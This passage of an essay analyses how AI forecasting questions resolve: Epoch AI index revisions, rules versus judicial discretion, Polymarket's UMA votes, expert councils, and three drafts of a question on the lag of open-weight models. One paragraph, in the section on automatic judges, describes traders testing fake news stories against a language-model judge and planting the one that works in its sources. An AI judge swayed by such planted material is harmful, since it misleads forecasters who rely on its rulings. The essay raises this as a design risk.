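- The adjustment instruction: if the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them "to be comparable to the current scores", or resolve the question as ambiguous.

Eli Lifland, who also settled the 2025 survey, has the final say.

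These instructions conflict most clearly if Epoch AI rescales the index. Suppose it subtracted 50 points from every score. Astra's 167 would become 117, and under the update instruction the question would resolve to "below 155", the lowest answer. Under the adjustment instruction, Lifland could add the 50 points back, as any reasonable judge would, but the text doesn't require it.

A change of method is harder to handle. Suppose Epoch AI replaces its S-shaped curve with a better one, which leaves the anchor models at 130 and 150 but moves the best model from 168 to 171. If this counts as an improvement in measurement, the update instruction applies and the answer is 170–175. If it counts as a change of meaning, Lifland may convert the score back to 168, and the answer is 165–170. The criteria include no test for distinguishing the two. They also don't specify when to convert and when to void,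 or which conversion method to use.

Two smaller gaps concern time. The question resolves to the highest score "reported by Epoch AI as of December 31, 2026". If Epoch AI gave a model 170.2 in October and lowered it to 169.7 in December after new results came in, either number could fit those words. The update instruction would favour the later one, but a routine re-estimate isn't among the events that trigger it. Similarly, if Epoch AI evaluates a model late, it may have re-estimated all the scores by then, and the criteria don't specify whether the other models should keep their December values.

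The copy of the criteria refers to 37 benchmarks, but Epoch AI's list has since grown to 59. In November 2026 Epoch AI also reported on a new statistical method for the index. Both changes trigger the update instruction, so the resolver should use the latest scores unless their meaning has changed. There is a fairly good case that it hasn't, because the anchors are still at 130 and 150. But the anchors mainly stabilize the scores of models near them, and the question is about models well above both.

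If the trend Epoch AI measured continued, the best score would rise from Astra's 167 in September to about 171.6 by 31 December. That is close to a boundary between answers, so a two-point shift caused by the new method could decide the outcome.

Forecasters on Manifold had become more optimistic by the spring. A copy of the market there gave a 33% chance of 175 or more on 25 March 2026 and 45% on 19 April. Forecasters still gave about 10% to scores below 165. Astra has now passed 165, so scores below that could win only if Epoch AI lowered its estimates or Lifland adjusted them. Any probability left on those answers mostly reflects the chance of a revision.

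Lifland has close ties to some of the people these decisions affect. He kept his own forecasts for 2025 anonymous, but colleagues at AI Futures Project competed under their names. AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was a joint project of AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI, so the judge and the source also work together. It mentions that Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. A high ECI score would fit that scenario better than a low one.

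Nothing suggests that he has favoured anyone, and someone who works with Epoch AI is well placed to understand what a change in its method means. But a forecaster who disagrees with a ruling has little to check it against, because the criteria don't include a test of comparability that an outsider could apply.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 70 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create but less to interpret and apply.

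Giving a judge discretion over how a forecasting question resolves saves work. A careful author might write clauses for a closed leaderboard, a corrected answer key, a new harness, a withdrawn model and thirty other events, of which perhaps one will happen. A judge only has to think about that one. For AI questions, Sempere says that authors can either leave a concept loose and accept that forecasters will interpret it slightly differently, or spend a great deal of effort making it precise. He thinks neither option is great.

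Counting forecasters' time can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, a detailed rule takes 20 hours to write, and each forecaster needs 10 minutes to understand it. A loose standard takes 2 hours to write and 10 hours to judge at the end, but each forecaster spends 20 minutes working out what the judge is likely to do. With 20 forecasters, the rule takes about 23 hours in total and the standard about 19. With 400 forecasters, the rule takes about 87 hours and the standard about 145. The totals are equal at 48 forecasters. Detailed rules are therefore most useful for popular questions, or when an author can reuse the same text in many questions.

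Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how complex it is. A rule can be very detailed, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards subtle. ISDA's fallback was complicated but left almost nothing to judge afterwards. An author who worries that a fixed criterion is too crude can therefore add detail to it before leaving the decision to a judge.

A rule in a forecasting question gives a false "yes" when it is overinclusive (it catches cases its author didn't mean) and a false "no" when it is underinclusive (it misses cases its author did mean).

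### The spirit of a prize

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist and a critic of the Loebner Prize, makes a case for discretion that doesn't rest on cost. He wants AI researchers to compete for "inducement prizes", which reward whoever solves an important problem, as Britain's Longitude Prize of 1714 did. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, summarises Shieber's five principles for such prizes:

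- Occasionality: the organisers make an award only when someone deserves it, not every year.
- Flexibility: they follow the spirit of the rules, not the letter, when they choose a winner.
- Transparency: the public can inspect the results.
- Absoluteness: a winner has to meet a fixed standard, not just beat the other entrants.
- Reasonableness: the goal is beyond the current state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond.

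Flexible judging is easy to defend for a prize, because the organisers are paying for a solution and get nothing if a contestant wins through a loophole. Whoever writes a forecasting question also wants to learn about the target, but forecasters have usually made their forecasts based on the wording, and a judge who departs from it may penalise the people who read it most carefully. Prize contestants may also lose by a flexible ruling, but they can aim at the spirit of the criteria from the start by trying to solve the real problem.

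The spirit of a rule can also be unclear, as it was with the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its sentences were meant to require common sense and to be impossible to solve from statistics about which words occur together. Cohn reports that language models such as BERT, which learn from large collections of text, then reached about 90% on one set of 273 sentences, which surprised the challenge's creators. A judge following the letter of the rule would say the machines had passed, but one following its spirit would have to decide whether the models had understood the sentences or had only found better statistics, and experts still disagree about that. The dispute doesn't affect Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, which requires only a score of 90%.

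Discretion works best when the judge can easily tell that a result isn't what the question was meant to cover, as when a warship accidentally runs over a fishing boat, and much less well when people disagree about what the target means.

### Forecasting the judge

If a judge may depart from the written criteria, forecasters have to predict the judge's ruling as well as the event. *When prediction markets fail*, from the venture capital firm a16z's cryptocurrency arm, describes how prices mix the event's probability with traders' beliefs about the ruling when traders distrust the way a market settles. For example, traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders then had to guess whether "official information" or a "consensus of credible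 reporting" would decide how the contracts settled.

A formula makes the objection exact. Let T mean that the target is met, s the chance of a "yes" if it is met, and f the chance of a "yes" if it isn't. Then

P(yes) = sP(T) + f(1 − P(T)).

This is the arithmetic we used in the first section for a mismatch between measure and target, except that s and f now also include the resolver's decisions. The table compares a rigid rule with a judge when P(T) is 50%, using illustrative values of s and f.

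| | Rigid rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| f | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| P(yes) | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| Chance that T is met, given "yes" | 92% | 86% |
| Chance that T is met, given "no" | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of a wrong outcome | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Forecasters with the same view of AI would answer 32.5% to the question with the rigid rule and 52.5% to the other. A "yes" under the rigid rule is slightly more reliable, because false ones are rare, but a "no" is much less reliable, because the rule misses 40% of the cases where the target is reached.

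With these numbers the judge makes fewer mistakes overall, but only because the target is fairly likely. The judge catches 30 percentage points more of the cases in which T is met, and wrongly accepts 10 points more of the cases in which it isn't. The judge is therefore the better choice if

0.30 × P(T) > 0.10 × (1 − P(T)),

which means that P(T) has to be above 25%. If the target has only a 5% chance of being met, the rigid rule is wrong about 7% of the time and the judge about 15%. A lenient judge is a poor choice for a question about an unlikely breakthrough, since most of the occasions for leniency will be false alarms.

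The objection has most force when nobody knows s and f. A reader who knows both can work backwards from the forecast:

P(T) = (P(yes) − f) / (s − f).

With the judge, a forecast of 52.5% implies that T has a probability of exactly 50%. If the judge is new and f could be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, the same forecast could imply a probability anywhere from 56% down to 42%. The best forecasters may simply be the ones who know the judge's habits. A rigid rule's s and f are also unknown, but anyone can study its text and look for cases it would miss. A judge can reduce the uncertainty by publishing past rulings with reasons, or by ruling on invented cases before the question opens.

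A council can improve s and f if its members make different mistakes. With three judges like the one in the table, a majority vote would raise s to 0.97 and lower f to 0.06 if their errors were independent. If all three had read the same persuasive blog post, the council might do no better than a single judge.

Voiding can distort a forecast in a less obvious way. A forecaster gets no score on a void question, so the best answer is the probability of "yes" given that the question isn't void. Suppose that a resolver otherwise makes no mistakes, but voids 30% of cases in which T is met and 5% of cases in which it isn't. With P(T) at 50%, the right forecast is

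0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475) = 42%.

A very capable AI model can saturate the tests and make its own score meaningless, so the option to call the ECI question ambiguous is perhaps most likely to matter if progress is unusually fast. If so, voiding the question would remove high outcomes from the record more often than low ones.

### Votes by people with money at stake

Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, a service whose users vote with digital tokens. People with more tokens have more votes, and most voters are anonymous. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal analysed a year of these votes and linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake in the disputed contract. In most disputes, the ten largest token holders had over half of the votes.

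The 300 disputes are a minimum, since reporters can't link every anonymous voter to an account. But a single voter with a stake in the outcome and few tokens may have had no effect, so the count doesn't measure how many outcomes were wrong. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the newspaper that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

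One voter, who goes by "Scout", openly defended voting on contracts he had bet on. He argued that people without money at stake spend five minutes at most on a dispute, while traders have a reason to find the right answer. That may be true of someone who does the research first and then bets on the result, but someone who already holds a "yes" contract has a reason to vote "yes" whatever the research shows.

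UMA also fines people who vote with the minority. The fine is meant to encourage correct votes, and it does if voters expect each other to vote correctly. But a voter who thinks "no" is right and expects "yes" to win has a reason to vote "yes" to avoid the fine. Forecasters therefore also have to consider what voters expect one another to do. a16z crypto gives the example of a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, on which people bet over $200 million. It first settled as "yes", after the BBC and others had described his clothes as a suit, but UMA's voters then changed the outcome to "no".

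A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote. That is an average over every contract on the site, including many whose outcome nobody could dispute, so the rate must be higher for contracts with vaguer wording. Disputes in 2026 had passed 1,150 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025, though the number of contracts was also growing.

Polymarket has on rare occasions overruled a UMA vote, and it regularly issues "clarifications" to contracts to prevent disputes. For a trader on an AI contract, these clarifications may matter more than the votes, because they are much more common and can change how a resolver reads the criteria while people are still trading.

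### How often questions end without an answer

The 0.2% is the share of contracts on which people disagreed enough to vote. It measures a different failure from the roughly 8% of Metaculus questions that the site has voided, meaning it closed them without an outcome. A site that never voided a question would have a perfect record on the second measure, even if it settled many questions wrongly.

FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* attributes the 8% to "ambiguity or other issues" without separating them. FutureSearch, the company behind the set of 1,499 questions written by language models, estimates that about 4% of its own questions should be void, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. That interval includes the 8% for Metaculus, so the difference could be chance. FutureSearch's questions also covered only a few months, so their sources had less time to fail.

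Error rates are harder to find than voiding rates, because measuring them requires settling the same questions twice. FutureSearch did this for 100 questions. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled each one, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties, and they made 4 errors when compared with a human expert. This is a good result, but the questions were easy. Only 1,499 of 14,073 candidates had passed the company's checks for clarity and other qualities, so the models rarely faced wording that causes disputes. They still had trouble confirming that something had not happened, since failing to find evidence of an event isn't strong evidence that it didn't occur. The same problem would arise for a question about whether any model has reached a score that few people report.

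### Councils and automatic judges

For questions whose answers no website publishes, authors have often proposed a resolution council, a standing group of experts who give their best estimate when a question closes. The compilers of the 2019 question database recruited volunteers for one. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relies on a council for many of its most important entries, such as how much computing the largest training run by a given date will have used.

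One entry on the list would measure progress without depending on any single benchmark. For each benchmark in a large public collection, the council would estimate the computing needed to match the best result of April 2023, first with the methods of that month (C₁) and then with those of a later year (C₂). The number of halvings is

log₂(C₁ / C₂).

If a result that took 800 units of computing in 2023 takes 100 units later, the computing required has halved three times. The question resolves to the council's estimate of the average over all the benchmarks. The council can use its judgment on facts that are hard to measure, but not on what the question means. This power is narrower than deciding whether new scores are "comparable" to old ones, and forecasters can more easily predict how the council will use it.

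A council also has to know more at the end than forecasters did at the start. The list's example is a question about how much risk of human extinction a much larger training run would create. A council could give a number, but it wouldn't necessarily have better information than the forecasters, so the forecasters' scores would mostly show how well they had guessed the council's opinion.

Finance has had such councils for years, and their members have much more at stake than volunteers do. When a company or country may have defaulted on its debts, an ISDA committee of major market participants votes on whether the event counts under contracts that insure against default. a16z crypto reports that critics find the process opaque, inconsistent and open to conflicts of interest. People often make the same complaints about UMA. Choosing members for their expertise does not remove conflicts of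 interest if most of the experts trade in the same market.

a16z crypto would rather use a language model as the judge. The author of a contract would name the exact version of the model, the instructions it will receive and the sources it may search, and nobody could change them after trading starts. The model can make mistakes, but traders know in advance which model it is. In the terms of the formula, they could estimate s and f by running it on invented cases. A human judge would hardly have the patience for hundreds of those.

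Being able to test the judge also helps anyone who wants to deceive it. A trader could try thousands of fake news stories in private until one produced the desired ruling, then plant that story in a source the model will search. Developers also withdraw old models, so the judge may no longer be available when a long-running question resolves. The question's author could choose a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, or name a successor in a fallback clause. But if the successor applies the criteria more leniently, s and f will change partway through the question.

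## One question written three ways

One way to compare rigid rules with discretion is to write the same question several ways and see where the outcomes differ. This section uses the question "Will the best open-weight model be less than three months behind the best closed model on 31 December 2027?" The question, its three drafts and all the scores for 2027 are invented for illustration.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access instead. Epoch AI sorts open-weight models by licence. The Chinese company Moonshot restricts the use of Kimi K2 Thinking but not of its later model, Kimi K2.6. If the criteria only require an "open" model, the resolver has to decide whether Kimi K2 Thinking counts.

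### The current lag

In its most recent estimate for general capability, dated 29 May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January. The 90% interval for the gap in points was 7 to 11. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, had no newer general estimate by the end of October.

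To get the four months, Epoch AI repeated a calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since then.

The second step is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average would have been six months.

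Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The difference doesn't show that the lag has grown, because the interval includes four months, and the older figure covers almost three years and averages over levels of capability instead of days.

Both estimates may be too low. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also that private tests may exaggerate it, because people often run open-weight models through outside providers that may serve them badly.

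Newer figures vary with what people measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months in September, and tighter controls on chips and on copying from closed models could increase it to nine. Three months is therefore a fairly good threshold for the question, since neither yes nor no is a safe answer.

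### Points and months

There are two natural definitions of the gap on a given day:

- Gap in points: the best closed model's ECI score minus the best open-weight model's.
- Gap in time: the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3 with 157.33 and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5 with 162.48, a gap of 5.15 points. The first closed model to reach Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the gap in time was 180 days, or 5.9 months.

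To convert points to months, we need the rate at which the best models improve:

months = 12 × points / points per year.

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, 5.15 points corresponds to 4.4 months of progress, a month and a half less than the gap in time. Three months of progress corresponds to 3.5 points at that rate, or 3.75 points at 15 points a year. If a re-estimate changes the difference by one point, the answer changes by 0.8 to 0.9 months, depending on the rate.

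Re-estimates can be larger than that. In Epoch AI's May table, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.75 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. In September it was 10.71 points ahead, although neither model had changed. The extra roughly three points amount to about two and a half months, nearly the question's whole threshold.

The two definitions can also give opposite answers, because closed models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model came out on 1 June 2027 with 184 points, well above its predecessors, and an open-weight model has 183 on 31 December. The open-weight model is one point behind, which is less than a month's progress, but a closed model had passed 183 seven months earlier. Suppose instead that the best closed score was 180 until 20 November, when a new model reached 186. An open-weight model with 180.5 on 31 December is 5.5 points behind, but only 41 days.

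The end date of the count matters too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the days until the open-weight model came out, not until today. On that count Kimi K3 was 133 days behind, and that figure would stay the same even if nobody released another open-weight model for a year. This suits a history of releases, but not a question about the gap on a particular day.

The first two drafts below use the gap in points because small errors affect it less than they affect the gap in time. If a re-estimate had raised Kimi K3 by 1.3 points in September, it would have overtaken GPT-5.4 Pro. The first closed model at its level would then have been GPT-5.5 Pro, from 23 April, and the gap in time would have fallen by seven weeks. The drawback is that converting points to time assumes a steady pace of improvement. If closed models were improving by 28 points a year in 2027, a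 gap of 3.5 points would be only six weeks.

### The three drafts

Draft A is a fixed rule with a frozen method:

1. The question resolves "yes" if the best open-weight model scores less than 3.5 ECI points below the best closed model, or above it. Otherwise it resolves "no".
2. An open-weight model is one whose full weights anyone can download free of charge at noon UTC on 31 December 2027, under any licence. A closed model is any other model that the public can use at that time.
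3. The resolver calculates the scores with the code, benchmarks, inclusion rules and anchor models in Epoch AI's public repository on 1 January 2027. The data are the benchmark results that Epoch AI has published by noon UTC on 31 December 2027.
4. The resolver uses unrounded central estimates and ignores any model that the code doesn't score.
5. If either group has no model with a score, the question is void. No later change by Epoch AI affects these rules.

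Draft B is a fixed rule with a written succession procedure:

1. The question resolves "yes" if the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models, divided by the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is less than 0.175. Otherwise it resolves "no". (The two anchor models are now 20 points apart, so this is the same as 3.5 points.)
2. "Open-weight" and "closed" have the same meanings as in draft A.
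3. All scores are unrounded central estimates from the newest edition of the index on 31 March 2028. Only models released by 31 December 2027 count.
4. If that edition dates from before 31 December 2027, the resolver uses the newest version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index instead. The question then resolves "yes" if no closed model released before 1 October 2027 scores as high as the best open-weight model.
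5. If Artificial Analysis has published no scores since 31 December 2027 either, the question is void.

Draft C states the target and names a judge:

1. The question resolves "yes" if the best open-weight model on 31 December 2027 is more capable than every closed model that existed three months earlier, whether or not the public could use it.
2. "Capable" refers to the general range of work that people give AI models, including programming, research and the use of ordinary software.
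3. N, a researcher whom the author names when the question opens, decides by 31 March 2028. N may use any evidence and must publish the reasons.
4. N must answer "yes" or "no" and may not void the question.

Draft C is looser than the others, and it also lets the judge consider what people can do with a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in January 2025. In Epoch AI's September table it is three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out 34 days earlier, so a rule like draft A's would have resolved "yes" on the day R1 came out. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a judge who mostly agreed with them could have answered "no" in 2025.

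### Five events

Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026 and, at the same pace, 184 a year later. Suppose the best closed model, X, came out in November 2027 and scores 184. The best closed model before October scored 180, and the best open-weight model, Y, scores 181. Y trails X by 3 points, or 2.6 months at that pace, and N agrees that Y is better than anything from September. If nothing unusual happens, all three drafts resolve "yes". The table changes one thing at a time.

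| Event | A: frozen method | B: succession | C: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI adds benchmarks, and the refit raises X by one point | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| Epoch AI doubles the number of points between the anchors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The index closes on 30 June 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stronger closed model, finished in September, stays private | Yes | Yes | No, if N trusts the developer |
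| Y has too few results for a score | No | Yes, if results arrive by March | Probably yes |

In the refit, the new benchmarks aren't on draft A's frozen list, so the gap stays at 3 points. Draft B follows the new edition, where the gap is 4 points and the answer is "no". N could agree with either, depending on whether the new benchmarks seem to measure X's ability better or just to suit X. Draft A freezes only the method, though, so new results on the old benchmarks could still move its scores by a point. The author can't exclude those results without excluding every model from 2027.

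*The new scale.* All three drafts give the same answer here, but only because draft B uses a ratio. On the new scale the gap is 6 points and the anchors are 40 apart, so the ratio is still 0.15. A threshold of 3.5 points would have changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The ratio doesn't correct for a change in what an anchor refers to, and Epoch AI has already made one. When it launched the index, it gave 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort and scored the high-effort setting separately at 148.45. Its later tables give both settings a single score of 150. If such a change put the anchors 5% further apart in raw capability, a gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 3.4, and the answer would change from "no" to "yes".

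*The closure.* Draft A still produces an answer, but from results published by June. If the gap was 5 points then, the question resolves "no" based on models that are at least six months old, and neither X nor Y affects the answer. Draft B switches to the Intelligence Index and resolves "yes" because no closed model from before October matches Y there.

This assumes that both indices rank the models in the same order, which they may not. yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index when it came out. On Epoch AI's September scores it was 6.9 months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached its level the previous November. Changing the source would have changed the answer to a question with a five-month threshold. Draft B's procedure is definite, but its successor index isn't a substitute for the original the way a secured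 rate plus a fixed spread was for LIBOR.

*The private model.* Drafts A and B count only models that the public can use, so they ignore the new one. Draft C counts it and resolves "no" if it was already better than Y in September. N may have little evidence for deciding that, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders couldn't independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. N would have to rely on the developer's own tests, or on the word of the few customers with access. Deleting "that the public can use" from draft B wouldn't help much, because Epoch AI would still need benchmark results for the model.

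*The missing score.* Suppose Y comes out on 20 December and has only three results by the end of the year. Draft A then uses the next open-weight model. If that model scores 177, the gap is 7 points and the answer is "no". Under Draft B, testers have three more months, but any refit in those months can affect the result.

Even a fully tested model can lack the four scores between 10% and 90% that Epoch AI requires. This is a serious problem for draft A, because its benchmarks can't be replaced as they saturate. By the ECI formula, a model with an ECI of 184 should score about 96% on WeirdML's machine learning tasks, which is too high to count. If most of the frozen benchmarks also saturate, the code will leave out the best models in both groups and compare weaker ones.

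N allows an estimate from three results, but such estimates are unreliable. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought its data overstated the gap, because it had too few results to score newer open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It expected gpt-oss-120b to beat the May 2025 version of R1, the best open-weight model with a score at the time, but gpt-oss-120b later scored about a point lower. Epoch AI was still right that a better model was missing, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025, later scored about three points above R1.

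### Additions that bring the drafts closer together

*Several measures and a majority.* The question could resolve "yes" if at least two of the ECI, the Intelligence Index and a set of private tests put the gap under three months. A single odd refit then couldn't decide the outcome. But a majority helps only if the measures have different errors. The two public indices probably share many errors, since developers train for the same well-known benchmarks, and all three measures would miss a private model.

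With more sources, there are also more that can change or close, and the question's author needs a rule for a tie if only two remain. The sources may also measure different skills. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. The closest forecasting projects have come to a majority rule is requiring every criterion or accepting any one. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires all four of its criteria, while the 2019 question on high school mathematics accepted any one of three.

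*A margin for error.* The criteria could require a gap below 2.5 points for "yes" and above 4.5 for "no", and void anything in between. A one-point refit could then void the question but not reverse its answer. However, many questions would be void. If forecasters expect a gap of 3.5 points, give or take 2, about 38% of outcomes would fall in the middle. A margin on one side only, like Epoch AI's 5% test, voids no outcomes but moves the threshold, which in Epoch AI's case changed the average lag from six months to four.

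The resolver could instead settle the question at the fraction of score sets from Epoch AI's new method in which the gap is below 3.5 points. If that happened in 62% of the sets, the question would settle at 0.62. Kalshi does something similar when it splits a dollar between tied companies. Under this rule, forecasters would also have to predict how uncertain Epoch AI's estimates will be.

*Archived raw scores.* The question's author can save the benchmark results and the code when the question opens, and the resolver can do the same when it closes. Anyone can then check how much of a change, such as the three-point difference between Epoch AI's May and September tables, came from new models and how much from a refit. Storage costs almost nothing. Running old benchmarks on new models is harder, and an archive can't do it. Some benchmarks' owners also keep the tasks secret. Epoch AI offers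 the exact data behind its September trend for download. Among forecasting projects, the 2019 question database came with spreadsheets of data, though these recorded the past and were not meant to settle later disputes about versions.

*A chain of shorter questions.* Two half-year questions could replace the year 2027. Each asks how much the gap will change on the edition that is current when it opens. Say that the gap is 5.0 points in January and 4.2 in June on the first edition. A new edition then puts the June gap at 5.2, and by December it has fallen to 4.0. The chain adds up only the changes within each edition:

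5.0 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 3.0.

The chain gives "yes", while the newest edition alone gives "no". Each question in the chain covers a shorter period, so its source is less likely to disappear before the question resolves, and forecasters never have to predict a change of edition. But if the revision from 4.2 to 5.2 corrected a real mistake, the chain leaves out the correction. Nobody can forecast the second link properly until its edition exists, so the chain also gives less information about December 2027 to someone who needs it in January. The AI 2025 and AI 2026 surveys resemble a chain with yearly links because the organisers choose new measures each year, but the organisers don't join the results into one series.

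*Two published outcomes.* Forecasters could compete on draft B alone while N also publishes a verdict under draft C that doesn't affect their scores. For the private model, the record would read "Rule: yes. Judge: no." Readers would learn that the measure had missed something, and nobody who had read the criteria carefully would lose points for it. After several dozen such questions, the record would also show how often the rule gives a "yes" when the judge thinks the target was missed, and a "no" when the judge thinks it was met.

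The main drawback is the time the judge would have to spend, and people may quote whichever verdict suits them. Forecasters would also be answering draft B, so their probabilities wouldn't directly measure the chance of a "yes" from N. The Manifold market on whether Metaculus's stronger AGI question is too weak is close to this arrangement, since its verdict is separate and leaves Metaculus's criteria unchanged.
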